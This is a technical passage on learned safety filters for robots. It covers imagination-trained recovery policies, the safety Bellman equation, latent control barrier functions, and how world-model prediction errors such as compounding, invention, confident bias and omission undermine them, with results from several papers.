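The planners in Recovery RL and LS3 run their models while the robot is moving. A world model can instead generate imagined experience during training, so the recovery policy does not have to plan at run time. The latent safety filters of 2025 and 2026 generally follow this design.

### Practice in imagination

A round of training goes roughly like this:

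1. Pick a recorded image at random and encode it to get a starting latent state.
2. Let the recovery policy choose an action, and let the world model predict the next latent state.
3. Score the state with a failure classifier, and store the transition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from another image.
5. Train a critic and the recovery policy on the stored transitions.

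The starting states have to come from real images because, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, an arbitrary latent state may not correspond to any image in the training data. Each imagined sequence also has to end before its predictions become unreliable, so in their simulated driving task they stopped after 25 steps. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* uses 50 steps from each of 1,024 starting states, which gives 51,200 imagined transitions with no additional real pouring.

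The recovery policy can account for dangers beyond the end of a short sequence, because the critic's estimate at the last step covers everything that would happen later.

### From a failure margin to a safety value

The failure classifier outputs a margin l(z), which is positive if the latent state z looks safe and negative if it shows a failure. Nakamura and colleagues train it with a loss of max(0, δ − l(z)) for safe states and max(0, δ + l(z)) for failures. The loss is zero once every safe state scores above δ and every failure below −δ. For their experiments on a real robot arm, the lead author went through 1,300 recordings and marked the frame where each failure began. This took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per recording.

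The margin describes only the present, so a block that has just begun to tip still counts as safe. To include the future, take the lowest margin along a path of latent states z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on:

min( l(z₀), l(z₁), l(z₂), … )

If this number is negative, the path contains a failure. The robot can choose its actions, so the safety value V is the best such minimum it can achieve:

V(z₀) = max over actions of min( l(z₀), l(z₁), l(z₂), … )

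The robot is already in z₀, so no action can change l(z₀), and that term can move outside the maximum:

V(z₀) = min( l(z₀), max over actions of min( l(z₁), l(z₂), … ) )

What remains inside is the same problem one step later. Once the first action a has led to z₁, the best the robot can achieve from there is V(z₁). Writing z for the present state and z′ for the next one gives:

V(z) = min( l(z), max over a of V(z′) )

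This is the safety Bellman equation, which comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. If V(z) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. The recovery policy chooses the action that leads to the highest V(z′). If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses the average of their values.

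In one example, a gripper holds a block in a stack. The table shows the margins for easing back and for pulling hard, each followed by the robot's best attempt to save the stack. Nothing changes after step 3.

| First action | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease back | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pull hard | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The calculation runs backwards from step 3. For easing back, the value is 0.7 at step 3, min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4 at step 2 and min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3 at step 1. For pulling hard, it is −0.8 at step 3, min(−0.1, −0.8) = −0.8 at step 2 and min(0.2, −0.8) = −0.8 at step 1. The current value is therefore min(0.6, max(0.3, −0.8)) = 0.3, and the recovery policy eases back.

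One step after a hard pull, the stack is still standing with a margin of 0.2, but its value is already −0.8. The 14-step warning before the red blocks fell, described earlier, came from this difference between margin and value.

### Discounting, and the contrast with summed risk

The equation has a flaw as a training target, because it can have more than one solution. Suppose every margin is 0.2, so every state is safe. A critic that outputs −0.9 everywhere still satisfies the equation, since min(0.2, −0.9) is −0.9, and training would never correct it. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 solves this:

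V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min( l(z), max over a of V(z′) )

With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side for the mistaken critic is 0.02 − 0.81 = −0.79. The critic's output therefore starts to rise, and repeated updates bring it to the correct value of 0.2.

Discounting also makes distant failures look less serious. In the example, a γ of 0.9 raises the value of pulling hard from −0.8 to −0.51. If the margin stays at 0.6 until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −0.8, the value k steps before the failure is 0.6 − 1.4γᵏ. With a γ of 0.9, this value is negative only in the last eight steps. With a γ of 0.9999, which Nakamura and colleagues used, it is negative for about the last 8,500 steps, though errors in a learned critic would shorten that warning.

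Recovery RL's safety critic adds up discounted probabilities of violation, whereas V depends only on the worst moment. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnySafe* that the minimum over time records whether the robot ever entered the failure set. With a discount factor of 0.85, the safety critic scores the hard pull at 0.85² = 0.72 and easing back at 0. If the stack nearly fell while the robot eased back, the critic would still score easing back at 0, but V would drop from 0.3 to almost 0.

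Summed risk can also build up over time. If a policy has a 1% chance of an accident at every step, the undiscounted risk over 100 steps is 63%, even if the robot could avoid all of them. V is instead based on the best available actions. This may be why it can use a discount factor so close to 1, while Recovery RL's critic did not separate safe states from unsafe ones well when its discount factor was too high. In practice, a learned recovery policy provides the maximum over actions, so a poor policy can make an escapable state look inescapable.

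### Latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues call their filter LatentSafe. It predicts the state one step after the task policy's proposed action and allows the action if that state's value is above a threshold. In theory the threshold could be 0, but they used 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors.

The first test of the design used a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, where the exact safety value could be calculated for comparison. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, the recovery policy working from images kept the car safe in 240, and a policy trained on the car's exact position kept it safe in 246. When the world model was trained on recordings without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if escaping required a right turn.

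The simulated task with red and green blocks gives a direct comparison with summed risk. The baseline used the same world model and failure classifier, and it also trained its recovery policy in imagination, but its critic learned Q_risk. Each method had 50 attempts:

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
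| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 20% and 28% is only four attempts and could easily be chance. The stronger result is that the risk critic got violations down to 22% only at its stricter threshold, where the robot failed to finish 70% of the time. Two thresholds are a small sample, though, and LatentSafe still toppled a block in one in five attempts.

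The task on a real Franka arm was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The bag is soft, and the cameras can't show how the sweets are lying inside it. The 1,300 recordings consisted of 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely and 150 in which the sweets spilled. The world model, DINO-WM, used a pretrained image encoder called DINOv2, so it had to learn only the dynamics from the recordings.

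Nakamura and colleagues then needed a task policy that would reliably spill. They trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 73.4% of its 15 runs. LatentSafe reduced that to 26.4%, or four runs, and in three of those the policy spilled a single Skittle. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

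The same filter also worked with a human operator. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, slowed a side-to-side movement, and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The hardware tests compared the filter with the unfiltered policies but not with another safety method. They also recorded spills but not completed lifts, so they don't show how often the filter prevented a spill by preventing the lift.

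The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which spilled. M&M's bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised them as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### A planner and a trained policy on the same world-model design

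*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared planning at run time with a policy trained inside a world model, using the same world-model design for both. Simulated robots used camera images to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each version handled both the task and hazard avoidance, so neither was a separate recovery policy.

The planner tested 500 action sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, making 45,000 predictions for each action it took. The other version used 15-step predictions to train a policy and then acted without planning. The planner earned more reward in the button task, where the obstacles move. Huang and colleagues think this may be because it could predict the changing scene in real time. The trained policy did better at pushing the box. It learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the middle of the box. The planner had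 difficulty finding this method, perhaps because it could test only a limited number of short plans.

So neither design is better in every case. The evidence is learning curves from five runs per method. Each version collected its own experience during training, so the world models had the same design but were trained on different data.

The two versions also handled small errors in predicted cost differently. If the cost limit is zero and the model predicts even a tiny cost in a safe scene, no plan qualifies and the planner becomes too cautious to learn. Huang and colleagues therefore set the limit to 2. The trained policy could learn with a limit of zero on some tasks, though it needed more data. When the planner finds too few acceptable plans, it ranks all plans by predicted cost and favours the lowest. This is closer to a recovery than loosening the definition of safety, as LS3 does.

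*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) builds on SafeDreamer by training a policy on recorded data, then fine-tuning it on the robot. A learned function u estimates how likely the robot is to stay safe from its current state. Training weights the reward by u and the avoidance of violations by 1 − u, so the policy shifts gradually from pursuing the task to getting back to safety as u falls.

In five simulated navigation and pushing tasks with image observations, FOSP ended with an average reward of about 16 and an average cost of 0.54. After the same amount of training, the model-based version of Recovery RL reached a reward of about 7 and a cost of 0.91. This is one of the few comparisons with Recovery RL's planner on images, but it compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the planner with a policy trained in imagination.

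Cao and colleagues found that mostly safe recordings produced a reckless policy and mostly unsafe recordings produced an overcautious one. They attribute both results to the world model, which can't learn to predict costs accurately from unbalanced data.

They also had a Franka arm reach for targets around obstacles that were missing from its training data. It collided in 50 to 60% of the tests before fine-tuning and in 20 to 30% afterwards. During fine-tuning it still collided in 40 to 45%, so the real robot had some of the accidents that imagined ones are supposed to replace.

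### Barrier functions

The filters described so far do not intervene until failure is close, and then they take over from the task policy completely. A barrier function allows a more gradual response. It assigns each state a number B, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and limits how fast B may fall from one step to the next.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, learn such a function on latent states, together with the task policy and from imagined sequences. They call it "barrier-like" because it comes without a formal guarantee. Apart from having the right sign, it has to satisfy this condition, shown here with a constant α:

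B(z′) − B(z) + α · B(z′) > 0, or equivalently B(z′) > B(z) / (1 + α)

If α is 0.1 and B is 0.5, the next value has to be above 0.45, so the robot can approach danger only slowly. If the robot is in an unsafe state with a B of −0.5, the next value has to be above −0.45, so the robot has to move back towards safety. Training penalises the policy for breaking this condition. On a set of simulated safety tasks, Zhan and colleagues report significantly fewer violations during training than existing methods, with competitive rewards.

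However, their loss requires B to be positive in every state that doesn't yet show a violation, including states where failure is already unavoidable. For a block that has begun to tip, the conditions contradict each other because B must be positive now and stay positive at every later step, but must be negative once the block has fallen. The safety Bellman equation avoids this because V can be negative while the block is still upright, which makes V a natural candidate for a barrier function.

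### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, turned the safety value into a barrier function for an arm with cameras. Their filter, LatentCBF, picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies:

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · ( Q(z, a_safe) − ε )

Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a, a_safe is the recovery policy's action, and ε is a small allowance for errors. If a_safe has a safety value of 0.65, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, an action needs a safety value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56.

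The first problem is that a classifier has little reason to grade safe states. It can satisfy its training loss by giving nearly all of them a margin close to 1 and nearly all failures a margin close to −1. V is a minimum of such margins, so it also stays close to 1 until failure becomes unavoidable and then drops suddenly. The table uses invented scores to show what this does to the filter:

| Candidate action | Score with a graded margin | Score with a saturated margin |
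|---|---|---|
| Lift fast (proposed) | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Lift slowly | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Slide the bag along the table | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Recovery policy's action | 0.65 | 0.98 |

With graded scores, neither the fast lift nor the slow lift reaches the required 0.56, so the robot slides the bag. With saturated scores, every action meets the requirement of 0.84, so the robot lifts the bag fast. A few steps later, the only option left may be to let the recovery policy take over.

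Nakamura and colleagues also prove a limit on how steep V can be. Let L_l be the steepest slope of the margin and L_f the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. Then, if γL_f is less than 1, the steepest slope of V is at most:

L_l · max( 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) )

A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth safety value if the condition holds. With the paper's γ of 0.995, L_f has to be below about 1.005, so nearby states can hardly move apart. Contact can easily break that condition, because one of two almost identical grips can end with a full bag and the other with an empty one. The paper acknowledges this, and that nobody knows whether learned latent spaces meet the assumptions. The paper says the theorem shows that smooth values require smooth margins, but an upper bound shows only that smooth margins are sufficient. The experiments are better evidence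 that saturation is a problem in practice.

The remedy is a gradient penalty, borrowed from a method for training image generators. It penalises any difference between the margin's slope and a small target value, measured at random points on straight lines in latent space between safe states and failures. This makes the margin fall more gradually from safe to unsafe states and needs no extra labels.

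In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the largest single-step change in margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. When LatentCBF intervened, it changed the task policy's steering by an average of 1.3 with the ordinary margin and 1.1 with the smooth one. A filter that simply switches made larger changes with the smooth margin, averaging 2.0 compared with 1.5. The headline improvement of 45%, which compares LatentCBF with the switching filter when both use the smooth margin, is therefore partly due to the switching filter's larger corrections.

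Agrawal and colleagues instead get a graded margin by measuring how similar the current latent state is to the latent state of an image of the failure. A user can change what counts as a failure at run time by supplying a new image, without retraining the filter.

### Why the critic has to practise the task as well

The second problem comes from the imagined data. If the recovery policy chooses every action during training, the critic learns about cautious movements. In the Skittles example, such a policy may never grasp the bag. But at run time the filter has to score the task policy's grasps and lifts, which the training data barely cover. This causes the same kind of extrapolation error as the unrecorded twist in the section on model-free recovery.

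A barrier filter needs an accurate critic because it compares the critic's scores directly. For most other purposes, an inaccurate critic is tolerable if it still leads to a good policy.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore let the task policy choose the actions in half of the imagined sequences and the recovery policy in the other half. Each sequence lasts only eight steps, because predictions get worse over longer sequences. The stored data also pair each action with the same policy's next action, so the critic scores a lift partly by what happens if the robot keeps lifting.

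They tested this on the arm with a task policy that always lifted the bag diagonally by its closed end. Without a filter, the robot always spilled the bag's contents. A switching filter hardly let the bag move. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the movement, so the bag slid along the table. When they trained the critic without the task policy's actions, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

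In the main experiment, the task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Method | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, every run that would have spilled stalled instead. This is safer, but it clears no more bags from the table. The third row suggests that the barrier rule alone doesn't help if the margin is saturated.

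Success rates differed widely between the starting positions, which the averages don't show. Where the task policy always chose a safe grasp, every method succeeded in every trial. Where it always chose an unsafe one, LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 trials and the switching filter in two. In the third position, where the policy might choose either, LatentCBF succeeded in only 40% of trials and stalled in the rest. According to Nakamura and colleagues, it sometimes pushed the robot into situations unlike the task policy's demonstrations. LatentCBF's average success rate of 80% therefore depends on the mix of starting positions. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

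LatentCBF is also less flexible than LatentSafe. Its critic trains on one task policy's actions, so it may be less accurate with another policy or a human operator. LatentCBF also depends on the task policy having a safe way to do the job, which the policy used here had learned from its demonstrations.

Choosing a good action is harder than noticing a bad one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested learned critics on simulated manipulation tasks in which a task policy offered several candidate movements. When the choice mattered and the policy's default was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. The choice mattered in only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in the training data. Any filter that ranks actions needs data about such decisions, although these critics were not trained like LatentCBF's.

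### What a query costs at run time

A filter that only switches checks one action per step. LatentCBF compares thousands, so Nakamura and colleagues timed two ways of scoring them. The "model-based" query predicts the next latent state for each action and scores that state. The "model-free" query gives the current latent state and the action directly to the critic.

| Actions compared | Predict, then score | Ask the critic directly |
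|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 30 | 115 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 50 | Out of memory | 1.9 ms |
| 3,800 | Out of memory | 4.0 ms |
| 7,600 | Out of memory | 9.6 ms |

LatentSafe controlled the same kind of arm 15 times a second, which leaves 67 ms per step. That would be enough time to predict the outcomes of 10 candidate actions before choosing one, but not 30. Ten is very few for an arm whose actions have seven dimensions. Even LatentCBF's 7,600 candidates could not cover the whole action space, so they mostly lie on lines between the task policy's action, the recovery policy's action and standing still.

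These times are for a world model with 19 million parameters on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and a smaller model would be faster. *WAtcher* (2026) reduces the computation needed for prediction by reusing the task policy's video model. In its tests, the reused model detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 94.9% for a separately trained world model. Even a fast filter may need hardware that the robot can't carry. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a graphics card outside the robot runs the filter for a walking humanoid.

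In LatentCBF, "model-free" describes only how the critic is queried. The critic learns from next states predicted by the world model, whereas the critic in Recovery RL's model-free version learns from real transitions. The robot also still needs the world model's encoder to turn each image into a latent state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the world model can carry over into the learned safety value. If the model wrongly predicts that a stiff bag will hold its contents during a fast lift, the critic learns a high score for that lift, and querying it directly returns that score in a fraction of a millisecond.

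## How latent predictions go wrong and what each kind of policy then does

A latent dynamics model can mislead a recovery policy in four ways. Small errors can add up from step to step (compounding). The model can produce an unfounded prediction for a situation missing from its data (invention). It can be wrong even when every internal sign indicates that it is right (confident bias). The latent state can also lack information that safety depends on (omission). A single bad prediction may involve several of these faults, and a new camera image corrects only some of them.

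### Compounding

Suppose that one prediction from a correct latent state is off by at most e, and that the model stretches the distance between two latent states by a factor of at most L per step. After one step, the error is at most e. The next prediction starts from a slightly wrong state, so the model stretches the old error to Le and adds a new one of up to e. After three steps the total is at most L²e + Le + e, and after H steps it is at most:

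e · (1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e · (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the limit is eH. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version that also covers random dynamics, in which L is the smaller of the model's and the real system's stretch factors.

With an e of 0.1, the limits are:

| Steps predicted | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
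| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 1.50 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 47 |

LS3 plans three steps ahead in the pushing task, Recovery RL plans 15 in the block tasks, and the imagined sequences in Nakamura and colleagues' driving task last 25 steps. The columns show the three cases from *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026): the error levels off when L is below 1, grows at most in proportion to the number of steps when L is 1, and can grow geometrically when L is above 1.

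These are worst cases, so the 7.2 in the table is not a forecast for any robot. They occur only when every new error is as large as possible and points in the direction that the model stretches most. Asadi and colleagues show that this can happen in deterministic linear systems, but most real errors partly cancel. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) derives a similar limit and notes that its constants are conditions on the predictions under study, not measured properties of its models.

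In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one world model's error grew exponentially with the length of the prediction, while the errors of three others grew much more slowly. In a task with a spinning object, the error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. With a stack of blocks, the error may grow quickly and then fall. While the stack is close to tipping, a tiny difference in a push decides whether it falls, so L is large. Once the blocks are on the table, they hardly move and are easy to predict, but by then the prediction is no longer useful for recovery.

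According to *PlayWorld* (2026), small errors in the timing of a contact, the position of an object or the contact force can lead to a completely different outcome. Chaining many short predictions seems to add error. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a model that predicted five steps at once and chained two of these predictions had a lower latent error in all four test tasks than a model that chained single steps.

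Replanning limits prediction error because each new image gives the planner a fresh starting state, so the error grows over one plan instead of over the whole attempt. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated control tasks. When the model received a new image before each prediction, it stayed accurate in familiar situations, while in unfamiliar ones its error started high and fell as more images arrived.

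But a reset comes only after the robot has acted, and the planner chose that action based partly on the last and least accurate steps of its plan. *ContactWorld* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on 12 simulated tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and screwing in a bulb. The planner looked six steps ahead and replanned after every action, ten times a second. It succeeded in 20.7% of attempts with a wrist camera, 22.0% with a front camera, and 32.1% with point clouds, which give the position of surfaces in three dimensions.

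Adding touch generally slowed the growth of errors in long predictions but didn't always raise the success rate. The best combination of point clouds and touch succeeded 36.1% of the time. Compounding errors are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem in these tasks. The planner also scored only the final predicted state of each plan but executed only the first action. Vesessook and Yang warn about this mismatch, and some of the failures may come from the scoring.

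A policy trained in imagination gets no new images during an imagined sequence, so it may practise on latent states that have drifted away from anything the robot will see. Shorter sequences reduce this drift, and with the eight steps that LatentCBF uses, the limit in the example is 1.65 instead of 47. However short the sequences are, one-step errors can still travel backwards through the critic, because its target at each step includes its score for the next predicted state. At run time the policy acts on a newly encoded image, so it adds no further drift.

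A model-free policy doesn't predict states, so this kind of compounding can't occur. Its critic can still accumulate errors through its own targets, as described earlier.

### Invention outside the data

In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, and the training data contain no recordings of the car entering the rectangle. Their world model predicted that a car driven into the rectangle would disappear from it and reappear in a safe place.

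A safety value trained on this sequence will be too high, because the imagined future contains no failure. The predicted latent state doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar situation with one that looks like its training data. Seo and colleagues therefore warn that a check on the predicted state alone will be overconfident.

To investigate why this happens, Berger and colleagues trained recurrent world models on images from four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, with five training runs for each task. They made 50-step predictions from the states that were least familiar to the model. The predictions moved towards parts of the latent space that the training data covered well, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. In a similar running task, an ensemble that predicted measured positions and velocities, rather than latent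 states, became unstable. This instability is easier to notice than the drift in latent predictions because the predicted numbers become implausible.

Berger and colleagues describe this comparison as qualitative because they judged the movement from a two-dimensional projection of the latent space. None of their tasks involved manipulation. If the same error occurs with blocks, its direction will depend on the training data. A model trained mostly on standing stacks may wrongly predict a standing stack from an unfamiliar lean, which would make the recovery policy reckless. If the training data are mostly collapses, the model may instead predict a collapse that would not happen, making the policy too cautious.

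Training data will always have gaps. A Jenga tower, for example, can fall in a huge number of ways, and Seo and colleagues note that most of them are absent from the data. Gaps may not show until the robot touches an object. In the failures that *RoboWorld* (2026) describes, the generated scene was typically stable until contact, when the object sometimes disintegrated or changed into an unrealistic shape. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), also lists failures in which objects pass through each other, jump to another place or vanish.

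*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) measured such errors on a larger scale. Hansen and Wang collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them, and kept the other ten for testing. Some errors appeared before the model had predicted anything. For example, when the encoder and decoder reconstructed an image of an unfamiliar maze, they could put the agent and the goal in the right places but show the walls of a maze from the training data.

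The model's image quality was 38.3 decibels on a set of familiar tasks and 17.3 on unfamiliar ones. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so the squared pixel error was more than 100 times as large on the unfamiliar tasks. A planner that used a version of this model on those tasks scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions scored 0.12, so the model was still of some use.

In longer predictions, other errors appeared, such as a ball in Pong that jumped back into play after a goal. Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated where the data were sparse, and they argue that models invent things mainly because of gaps in data coverage. Over 9,000 test sequences, each of three signals of the model's uncertainty had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the error in predicted images.

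This is good evidence that the uncertainty signals are linked to bad predictions, but part of the correlation may come from how the two were measured. Each prediction was scored against repeating the last image, which is hard to beat when little moves. Each uncertainty signal was also divided by the amount of motion, so a nearly still scene tends to get both a bad prediction score and a high uncertainty score. The amount of motion alone identified bad predictions almost as well as the three signals did. The number of recorded frames per task was barely better than guessing at identifying them, which suggests that more footage of the same behaviour doesn't fill the gaps.

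When the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to safety, a planner's search tends to select that action, as it did with the jerk in the earlier example. A policy trained in imagination repeats the action thousands of times without it ever failing. If driving into the purple rectangle moves the imagined car to safety, training encourages the policy to drive into it.

A model-free policy makes a similar error, but in a score rather than a predicted scene. Its critic gives an unsupported low score to a movement that is not in the recorded data, such as the twist in the earlier example.

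### Confident bias

Disagreement between several networks, such as the five in PETS, reveals a bad prediction only if their errors differ. Suppose five networks predict that a nudge will tilt a vase by between 2.9 and 3.1 degrees, but it tilts by 9. The predictions differ by at most 0.2 degrees, although each is off by about 6.

Berger and colleagues found that networks can agree more as their predictions get worse. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed at each step of 50-step predictions. They also decoded the simulated body's positions from the latent states and compared them with the simulator's positions for the same actions. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the disagreement began high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the body's position kept growing.

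The drift towards familiar states explains this. Once a prediction has moved into a well-covered region, all five networks have learned what usually happens there, so they agree even if the real system is somewhere else. Disagreement was still a useful sign of whether a single step was unfamiliar, but it did not track the error accumulated over the whole prediction.

The models' reward predictions were also systematically too high in imagination, though they were accurate when the models received a new image at each step. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because the regions well covered by the data happened to be those where the simulated body performed well. The same bias need not appear in recovery, where much of the data may show accidents.

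*When World Models Lie* describes a simulated robot arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The model was trained on 3,000 attempts, 1,286 of them failures. Even so, in a run with no deliberate disturbance, the LatentSafe filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The safety value put the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable tilts in the wrong place.

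In another test, a real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while the world model received images that were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second. The predictions no longer matched the scene, but in the run shown the disagreement between the networks in the ensemble stayed below its alarm threshold. This was probably because the old images still looked like ordinary training images, and an ensemble has more trouble detecting a late image than an unfamiliar one.

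Checking the critic against its own training target doesn't necessarily reveal errors in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the vase stays upright after a nudge. The critic learns a high value for the nudge, and the target agrees with it because the target is computed from the same wrong prediction.

Researchers have found that world models used to test robot policies often err towards predicting success. These models generate video of how a policy would behave, so researchers can run fewer tests on robots. In *GroundedDream* (2026), models without a correction for this bias overestimated success rates, especially for weak policies. The paper attributes this partly to training mainly on successful demonstrations. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports an optimistic bias for failures that depend on contact.

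*DreamTrue* (2026) reports results for a model called Ctrl-World over 240 simulated attempts. The model predicted success in 26 attempts that had failed, and its overall predicted success rate was 5.42 percentage points too high. Together with the share of its predicted successes that were correct, these figures imply that it also predicted failure in 13 attempts that had succeeded. It was therefore wrong about 18% of the failures and 14% of the successes, so its bias toward predicting success was smaller than it appears from the 26 errors alone.

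Larger errors appear near the point where a policy stops working. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a simulator on pairs of conditions that differed slightly in the position, orientation or size of objects. The pairs were selected because the policy's success rate dropped between the two conditions. In the main set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop. In one example, a robot puts cloth in a basket. Moving the basket makes the real success rate collapse, but the model still predicts success.

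The models also got the type of failure wrong. When the robot dropped the cloth, one model instead showed it trying to pick up the basket. Both attempts count as failures, so comparing success rates would miss the difference. The difference matters for recovery because a policy trained on the wrong kind of failure learns the wrong response. These studies are indirect evidence, since they tested whether video models predict task success, not whether recovery policies prevent accidents. They are still relevant because recovery policies act when the task policy is about to fail.

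Hansen and Wang found that a model can be biased toward predicting whatever usually comes next, ignoring the robot's action. When they shuffled the actions between recordings, the model's prediction error on the ten unfamiliar tasks increased by only 12%, so the actions had little influence on the predictions. With such a model, every plan has nearly the same predicted risk, and the planner's choice is close to arbitrary. A policy trained in imagination has the same difficulty, because no action seems better than another.

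When the latent model is confidently wrong, a planner can repeat the mistake in every plan. New images help only when they show the danger directly, for example once a vase is visibly tilting. With a policy trained in imagination, the mistake affects both the safety check and the recovery action. The check switches to recovery too late, and the policy may then choose an action that works only in the model.

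Model-free recovery avoids biased dynamics predictions, but its critic can be just as confidently wrong, even when both copies of it agree.

### Omission

Kim and colleagues distinguish two problems caused by missing information. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is violating the constraint now, for example because a colour image doesn't show the temperature of wax. In a prediction gap, it can recognise a violation but not foresee one, as with rice in an opaque bottle.

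The wax experiment also shows that an estimation gap can keep a policy trained in imagination from learning how to recover. The filter with only colour images usually intervened before the wax was too hot, although the timing varied widely. But the recovery policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate, because the filter had not learned that lifting it would help.

The world model's predictions may explain why. Over 16 steps, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat in 15% of the test sequences, compared with 0.4% for the model that also used infrared images. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would itself lead to a violation, and training on such predictions gives a policy little incentive to lift it.

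In these cases the camera image did not contain the information, but in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the image showed the block and the encoder discarded it. They developed a measure of how much this kind of loss causes a safety filter to reject safe actions.

A filter has to give the same answer to two situations if their latent states and actions are identical. Real latent states are almost never exactly identical, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar latent states and actions into groups called cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. Here is a small example:

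| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse all ten unsafe transitions. It has to refuse all of B and C, which contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions. Refusing only B and C is enough, so the overlap is 60%. The measure is sensitive to single transitions, since one unsafe transition in B accounts for 50 of the 60 safe transitions refused.

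Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three places where safety labels can enter the system. They can train a classifier on top of a frozen latent state, add the labels to the world model's own training loss, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. For the practical tests, they gave each design a trained classifier instead of one decision per cell, and set its threshold so that it accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions. Goals reached are for a planner that works with each filter:

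| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Unsafe actions caused by the block that the filter accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On top of a frozen latent | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| In the world model's loss | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| In a separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The column for the block shows that a filter that could not detect the block accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of it. The filter still met the 2% target for the overall error rate because most unsafe actions involved the maze's fixed walls.

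Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its attempts ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the separate encoder's latent state, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The filters on the other two latent states also prevented most collisions, but largely by stopping the ball. With these two filters, the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything in 61% and 68% of the attempts where a goal was reachable.

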